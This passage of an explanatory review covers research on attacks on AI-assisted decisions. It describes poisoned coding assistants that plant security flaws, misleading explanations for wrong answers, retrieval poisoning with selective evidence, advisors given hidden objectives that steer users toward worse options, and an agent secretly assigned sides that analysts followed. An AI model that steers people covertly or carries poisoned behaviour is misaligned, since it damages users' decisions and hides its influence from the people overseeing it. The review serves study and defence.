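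In the damage formula, p would be 0.01 for the scans with added cancers and 0.06 for those with cancers removed. Even a radiologist who never gave up a right answer would be wrong on 99% of the first group and 94% of the second. Keeping one's own judgment gives little protection when the attacker has corrupted the evidence it is based on. Agreement from the model may make things worse, since people tend to treat agreement as a sign that they are right.

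### Programmers with poisoned assistants

In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data. The model then gives harmful outputs in response to certain requests but otherwise works normally, which makes the attack hard to detect. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of poisoned coding tools on professional software developers. Of the 30 participants, ten used a poisoned tool that generated code from a description, ten used a poisoned tool that suggested how to complete the line they were typing, and ten had no AI tool. None of the developers knew about the poisoning.

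The developers wrote programs to encrypt social security numbers, search a student database and look up an internet address. The table shows the share of developers whose code had each security flaw and, in brackets, the share who introduced the flaw by accepting a poisoned suggestion.

| Security flaw | Code generation | Code completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
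| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database search | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

People can accept bad advice without being harmed by it, because they might have made the same mistake on their own. In the database search, nine of the ten developers with the code generator accepted its unsafe suggestion, but nine of the ten without a tool also wrote unsafe code. For the other flaws, the developers who used the generator did much worse than those who worked alone.

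No group used an unpoisoned assistant, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of using an assistant. Ordinary assistants also leave security problems. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but none produced a fully secure program either way. Poisoning an assistant therefore probably does less harm than a comparison with perfect advice would suggest.

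The developers with the completion tool accepted fewer poisoned suggestions mainly because most of them first searched the internet for example code. If they pasted it in, the tool made no suggestion, and if they typed it out, they already knew what they wanted to write. Those with the code generator usually started from its code. One of them completed the address task safely without using the tool, and explained that in an earlier task, "I started using the tool before brainstorming on my own."

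Some of the safe code involved little judgment. Eight of the ten developers without a tool avoided the unsafe system command because they used a function that was safe by default. The only one who wrote a safe database search did so by accident while fixing errors.

Security expertise gave no clear protection. None of the eight security specialists who had a poisoned tool used a safe encryption key, while two of the twelve other developers with a tool did. One specialist corrected the database search and the system command, but then hit errors creating a random key and accepted the tool's fixed key because time was short. Many of the specialists knew about the risks but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in time. With only four specialists in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of expertise.

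An attack can cause people to stop relying on a model only if they notice that something has gone wrong. Insecure code usually runs as expected, and several developers submitted theirs as soon as it did. In Fan and colleagues' framework, such code would pass the second assessment and could increase later reliance.

### Harm through lost trust in a sound model

Attacks with visible errors may do most of their harm later, when the model is giving good advice again. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023), tested this with 225 people who identified birds in photographs. Participants chose one of nine kinds of bird, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The AI was normally about 96% accurate, but the researchers made it wrong on five of the first 16 photographs. They picked these five at random for some participants, and for others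 they picked photographs on which people were likely to feel sure of their own answer.

Everyone then judged the same ten photographs with no attacks, and the AI was right on all of them. People who had seen it fail on photographs they felt sure about agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031), and so made more mistakes. The difference was small and explained only about 2% of the variation between people.

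Self-reported trust was also lower, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). It made no clear difference whether the AI's wrong answer was random or the one it had assigned the lowest probability.

The evidence that people rejected more advice is weaker than the agreement result suggests. Lu and colleagues also measured how often participants switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. This rate, which equals RAIR when the AI is always right, did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of the difference in agreement may therefore have come from participants' first answers.

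The experiment shows that some errors reduce trust more than others, but it had no group without attacks, so it does not show how much harm the attacks did overall. The damage formula illustrates how such harm could build up. Suppose the physician in the first example normally accepts right advice on 60% of the scans they first got wrong, but on only 30% after an attack. In every 100 scans, there are 20 that the physician first gets wrong and the model gets right, so the physician would miss six more corrections. They would also reject some wrong advice they would otherwise have accepted, but this would probably not make up for the loss, because the model is right more often than it is wrong.

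The two kinds of harm call for different responses. People who adopt wrong outputs need to become more sceptical, but greater scepticism would make matters worse for people who have lost trust in a sound model.

### Keeping human judgment independent

A person can catch a corrupted output only if their judgment rests on something the attacker has not corrupted. The simplest way to encourage this is to have people answer before they see the advice. This preserves their first answer, but the experiments on cognitive forcing showed that it can also make people reject more good advice. It doesn't help when the attacker has altered the scan itself, because the first answer will be wrong too.

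Another source of evidence can help in both cases. A radiologist can compare a suspicious scan with the patient's earlier ones, and a programmer can compare suggested code with the official documentation, as some developers did in the study by Oh and colleagues. Fan and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could check its camera images against map data at random moments. They have not tested this, and they acknowledge that extra checks could make systems slower and less pleasant to use.

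A second person who has not seen the advice is also an independent source. Suppose that two physicians are each right 70% of the time on their own and make independent errors, and that only the first sees the model's advice. In the low-stakes illustration, the first is wrong on 71% of attacked cases. If every disagreement leads to further tests that settle the matter, an error goes uncorrected only when both physicians are wrong, which happens on about 21% of attacked cases. But they would also disagree on about 35% of the cases where the advice was right, so this protection would require many extra tests.

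Adding people does not help as much if they all hear the same advice. In *Learning to Lie*, an adversarial AI assistant worsened the decisions of three-person teams answering trivia questions.

Slowing the interaction may help when people trust a model too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that this reduced overreliance but not underreliance. Showing people how the model reached its answer is less dependable. In the trial with the biased model, the explanations showed that the AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density, but according to the University of Michigan, this did not help clinicians recover their accuracy. An attacker may also manipulate the explanation, as *When AI Persuades* (2026) demonstrates.

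An organisation can also test whether its staff would notice bad AI advice. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose exercises in which an investigator secretly adds mistakes to an AI's advice. People pass if they recognise and reject the mistakes. For example, a doctor could alter a language model's diagnoses and see whether medical students report the errors. The exercises resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to test employees.

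Hunter and colleagues set out the following steps:

- Choose mistakes that are serious enough to matter but not too obvious.
- Assess the risk, and decide whether to run the drill during normal work or in a separate training environment.
- Run the drill, and stop it before anyone acts on a mistake in a way that could cause serious harm.
- Check afterwards for any harm, including anxiety among staff.
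- Help people who missed the mistakes, starting with a warning and moving on to training if necessary.

A drill during normal work shows more realistically how people behave, but a planted error could hurt a patient. To reduce this risk, managers could avoid running drills during emergencies or let doctors suspend them. In some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues think drills should take place only in training.

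A person can fail a drill without relying on AI too much. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A physician who is right 70% of the time might never give up a right answer and still accept 30% of planted errors, because they would have made the same mistakes without the AI. Investigators can reduce this problem by choosing cases that staff normally get right or by recording staff's answers before showing them the advice. They also need to plant more than one error per person, since someone who catches only half of them has an even chance of passing a single test.

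Passing a drill can also be misleading, because someone who rejects all advice will pass every drill but lose all the benefit of the model. Drills could encourage this by showing people errors that the model would not otherwise have made. Hunter and colleagues recognise the risk of underreliance and recommend explaining the purpose of each drill afterwards, but they have not tested whether drills improve decisions. A trial would need to measure how staff respond to both correct and incorrect advice, and run long enough to see whether any extra vigilance lasts.

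## When the explanation or the recommendation is steered

A physician who doubts a model's diagnosis can look at the scan again. If the model also gives reasons, an attacker can manipulate them so that a wrong diagnosis seems well supported and the physician sees no need to look. In the maze experiments, a highlighted path made the AI's mistakes easier to find, but a misleading explanation hides them. When two options are both reasonable, there is no mistake to find, but a model can still present the case for only one of them.

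### Misleading explanations of wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan, who also proposed the framework of two human checks, tested whether people trust wrong AI answers that come with persuasive explanations. They recruited 205 people from a US university and an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects including medicine and law, each with an AI's answer and a few sentences of explanation. Ten answers were right and had sound explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

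The researchers summarise the ratings with a "trust miscalibration gap":

gap = average trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations − average trust in right answers with sound explanations

If people can tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap is well below zero. At zero, they trust both equally, and above zero, they trust the wrong answers more.

In about 65% of the ratings, participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of 0.06. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76, a gap of 1.29.

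The near-equal averages probably make people look easier to fool than they were. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would tend to give their own knowledge as the reason, which would remove that rating from the first group. Across all the ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

The gap does not show how much the explanations contributed, because the answer and the explanation changed together. Some of the wrong answers may have looked plausible enough that people would have trusted them just as much without an explanation.

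Another limitation is that participants rated their trust but never had to choose an answer, so the results can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR, or entered into the damage formula. A person who rates an answer 4.5 out of 7 might adopt it, reject it or look it up. The researchers consider their estimates a lower bound for more complex settings, but professionals with training, records and colleagues to consult might be harder to mislead.

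*The Illusion of Choice* measures how a manipulated AI system affects people's decisions. The system looks up documents before answering. The researchers planted misleading documents and instructed the system to present the evidence selectively. In an artificial task with known right answers, this reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. AI agents that made the decisions on people's behalf became up to 28 points less accurate.

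### Which answers people trusted

In the experiment by Fan, Zhang and Yuan, people were fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones on easy questions and in some subjects, but not in others.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
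| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

The researchers suggest that people doubt themselves on hard questions and defer to the explanation. That could explain why people trusted wrong answers as much as right ones, but not why they trusted the wrong ones more. Perhaps they did so because writers of multiple-choice tests choose wrong options that tempt someone who half-knows the subject, while the right answer to a hard question may look strange.

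People trusted misleading explanations most when the explanations read like ordinary expert writing. Flattery and emotional appeals generally worked less well. A reader who looks only for an insincere tone would therefore miss the explanations that mislead people most.

Younger and less educated participants were worse at telling the answers apart. The gap was −0.14 for those aged 18 to 24 and −1.07 for those aged 65 or over, although few participants were that old. It was −0.19 for people with the least formal education and between −0.51 and −0.59 for people with degrees. These differences are less certain than the reported p-values suggest, because the researchers treated every rating as independent even though each person gave 40.

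The paper also counts people who strongly trusted AI beforehand among the most vulnerable. Their average trust in wrong answers was 4.61, higher than in other groups, but their average trust in right answers was 5.78. This gap of −1.17 means they told the two apart better than most participants. Whether they are more vulnerable in practice depends on how much trust a person needs before acting on an answer.

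Trust in one answer hardly affected trust in the next. The researchers estimated that

trust = 4.38 + 0.37c + 0.01r − 0.02cr

where c is 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and r is the same for the previous answer. Whether the previous answer was right therefore changed trust by only about 0.01 points. Over the whole session trust declined slightly, by about 0.005 points per question. The experiment had no step in which participants learned the right answers, so they had little reason to trust the AI less after it had misled them.

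The researchers also report that trust fell further after a run of detected attacks. But they counted an attack as detected whenever a participant rated a wrong answer 3 or lower. Someone who gives ten low ratings in a row is probably distrustful already, and would likely give another whether or not the earlier answers had lowered their trust.

### Advisors with a hidden objective

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published an experiment on steered advice, "Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice", in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes its method and results. The 233 participants considered everyday financial problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and emotional ones, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Each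 problem had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best.

Participants rated the options, discussed the problem with an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. They had one of three advisors:

- A neutral advisor tried to help the user.
- A steered advisor had a hidden objective. Its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options and none for the best one.
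- Another steered advisor had the same kind of objective and a set of established influence tactics.

All the advisors had a profile of the participant's personality.

The hidden objective multiplied the odds that people preferred an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for financial problems and 20 points for emotional ones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by five does not make the outcome five times as common. If 20% of people would prefer the inferior option anyway, the odds are 0.25, and five times that is 1.25, or 56% of people. If only 5% would prefer it anyway, the share rises to 21%.

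Most participants still called the steered advisors helpful. For financial problems, 86.8% and 78.9% did so for the two steered advisors, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. Some participants volunteered that the advisor might have an ulterior motive. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would see at most a modest drop, even though many of its users had ended up preferring worse options.

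The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect. An advisor can steer people by choosing which options to praise and which facts to mention, so a filter that looks for manipulative language might miss this steering.

These results are closer to decisions than trust ratings are, and the first set of ratings lets the researchers see what changed. But participants only stated preferences about hypothetical problems, and someone about to spend their own money might have compared the products elsewhere. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the researchers used hypothetical problems to protect participants. They also screened out people at risk and debriefed everyone.

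Google DeepMind (2026) examined manipulation on a larger scale, in nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers explicitly prompted AI to manipulate participants on subjects such as investments and health. They say the effects are hard to measure because they vary widely by topic, culture and context.

Well-meaning developers may tailor explanations to the criteria a user cares about to make a system easier to use, but this can also influence what the user chooses. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) varied how closely explanations matched the criteria of 167 people across three tasks. They describe the influence as dependent on context.

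### A trial with two defensible answers

Sabour and his co-authors designed some options to be worse than others, but much professional work involves choices on which competent people disagree. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces a randomised trial of such choices, in which professional analysts worked with an AI agent that favoured one side. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin give the full results in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

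Fifty analysts evaluated an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up, and its board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. The board would consider the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but did not say how to measure productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions each analyst had to make.

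| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms' levels, adjusting for differences between them |
| Farms to cover | Only those that signed up | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | In proportion to its production |
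| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Each of the first four decisions could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. For example, the service might raise yields by 4% on the 40% of farms that signed up, and be capable of raising them by 2% on the others. An analyst could then correctly report 4%, which meets the threshold, by covering only the farms that signed up, or 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8%, which doesn't, by covering all members.

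*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows how such choices can add up when AI agents work without a person. Agents assigned different beliefs tried different ways of analysing the same data, then tended to choose final analyses that fitted those beliefs.

In the Anthropic trial, the analysts used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for about an hour. For each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent was instructed to argue for. It had to argue honestly, without falsifying data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

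### How far the analysts followed the agent

On the first four decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so analysts who ignored the agent would still have chosen that option half of the time. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) therefore overstates the agent's influence when its headline claims that AI controlled 86% of top experts' key decisions.

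A better measure is how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. The two figures are equivalent, because

share who match the agent = 50% + difference / 2

If nobody picked an option just to oppose the agent, its lean determined 72% of these decisions. The other 28% would have been the same whichever way it leaned, and half of those happened to match its lean.

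The agent's lean had much less effect on the final recommendation. It raised the chance of the favoured recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but that difference of 23 points was even less certain (p = 0.110).

The agent may still have had a large influence on the recommendations through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the first four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always predicting the more common recommendation. By the last step, an analyst had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so the agent's opinion probably mattered less. Someone who wanted a particular recommendation might therefore have more success steering the measurements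 than arguing for the recommendation.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ("Experts follow the agent without noticing"), notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result. The late registration casts little doubt on an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the smaller ones.

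### Whether the analysts had a view of their own

On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to change. Cornelißen compares this with anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgments towards it.

But analysts who already had an opinion often gave it up. When the agent contradicted them, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This result probably comes from a small number of decisions, since analysts seldom took a side first. They had also gained something by hearing the agent's case, and changing one's mind after a good argument is reasonable. However, a coin flip decided which side the agent argued, and it would have argued just as readily for their original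 choice if the flip had gone the other way.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that the agent's positions had been assigned.

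These figures do not establish that the analysts, who had been asked to justify their choices and not to say where their reasons came from, were deceiving themselves. People who learn an argument from a textbook do not usually mention the book. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it. Either way, a manager who read only the analysts' reasons would rarely have learned that the agent had influenced them.

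People can also miss influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as undergraduates, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it.

### Expertise, trust and working without AI

All 50 analysts had passed a test of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. According to 新智元, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But they were new to farming, and Cornelißen notes that almost a third had no more than two years' experience as analysts.

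IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) ("AI quietly leads experts astray") reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 participants, and almost all of them followed the agent on most decisions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Expertise may also help less against this kind of influence. In the earlier study of agent-assisted work, only expert data scientists recognised or avoided the flawed label, which was a mistake that knowledge could expose. An expert who checks a defensible choice finds no mistake, and would have to ask why the agent had not presented the alternative to notice the steering.

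Another 11 analysts worked without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, which corresponds to six of 11 and three of 50. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. But 新智元 says these analysts chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in skill or working habits, so the comparison does not show how many errors the agent prevented.

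If the agent did prevent errors, refusing its help would protect one's independence but let more errors through. The agent may have improved the work where it could be checked while also making the choices that nobody could check. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes would approve of both the improvements and those choices.

### Why overreliance is undefined

When both options are defensible, no advice is wrong, so the term "overreliance" does not apply. RAIR and RSR are undefined for the same reason. The comparison rule also fails, because there is no probability of being right to compare between the person and the model.

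Researchers can still measure deference by counting how often people switch after the advice disagrees with them, or by assigning the advice at random and measuring how much decisions change. The 72-point difference comes from the second method. It measures how much the agent influenced decisions, but not whether that influence was harmful.

A single analyst who finds two methods equally good may lose nothing by letting an agent choose. But two options that are equally defensible to a statistician may not be equally good for the client. If the cooperative is short of land, yield per hectare may matter more to it than yield per unit of cost. An analyst who accepts the agent's choice without considering this has unknowingly made a decision for the board.

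Deference can also do harm when many people use the same model. When the agent was not assigned a lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so its ordinary preferences were far from random. Suppose ten teams choose independently between two equally popular methods. The chance that eight or more choose a particular one is about 5%. If all ten work with an agent that favours that method, and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance is about 85%. A reader who saw eight teams agree would take this as strong evidence, although most of the agreement came from one source. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn that such false consensus could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

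### Making the other side visible

Fan, Zhang and Yuan suggest that systems check the figures and citations in an explanation against a source and mark any they cannot verify. This might expose a false explanation of a wrong answer. It would not have helped the analysts, because their agent was instructed to argue honestly and influenced them by presenting only one side.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest instead that agents give the strongest case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Cornelißen recommends that people write down their own inclination before asking the agent. Turner recommends that analysts be able to explain how their conclusions would change under the alternatives. For example, an analyst of the farming data could report that the service meets the threshold when only the farms that signed up are counted but misses it when all members are counted, and leave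 the choice to the board.

The trial did not test any of these measures. Asking for the user's view first may not be enough, because analysts often abandoned their position when the agent disagreed. Presenting both cases seems more promising because it gives users something to weigh against the agent's argument. However, an agent with a hidden objective could still make the case it favors stronger than the other.

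### Self-confidence, stakes and complexity

None of the main results in these three studies relates deference to people's confidence before they received the advice. Fan, Zhang and Yuan found that people who went by their own knowledge were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but knowledge is not the same as confidence. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations afterwards as the other analysts, so their confidence did not indicate that they had deferred.

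None of the three studies varied the stakes either. Participants rated quiz answers, considered hypothetical problems or advised a fictional cooperative. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people followed wrong advice less when right answers earned money. Researchers can't use that incentive when both options are defensible, because there is no right answer to reward. They could instead tell some analysts that they will have to defend their choices to someone who prefers the other option.

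Most of the evidence on complexity comes from the quiz questions, where people lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as difficulty rose, but difficulty is only part of complexity. Sabour and his co-authors found larger shifts on financial problems than on emotional ones, though the two kinds of problem differ in too many ways to attribute this to complexity. The Anthropic trial used a single task. Its analysts resisted the agent most on the recommendation, the only decision for which the board had given them a standard, so a clear standard may protect people better than a simple task does.
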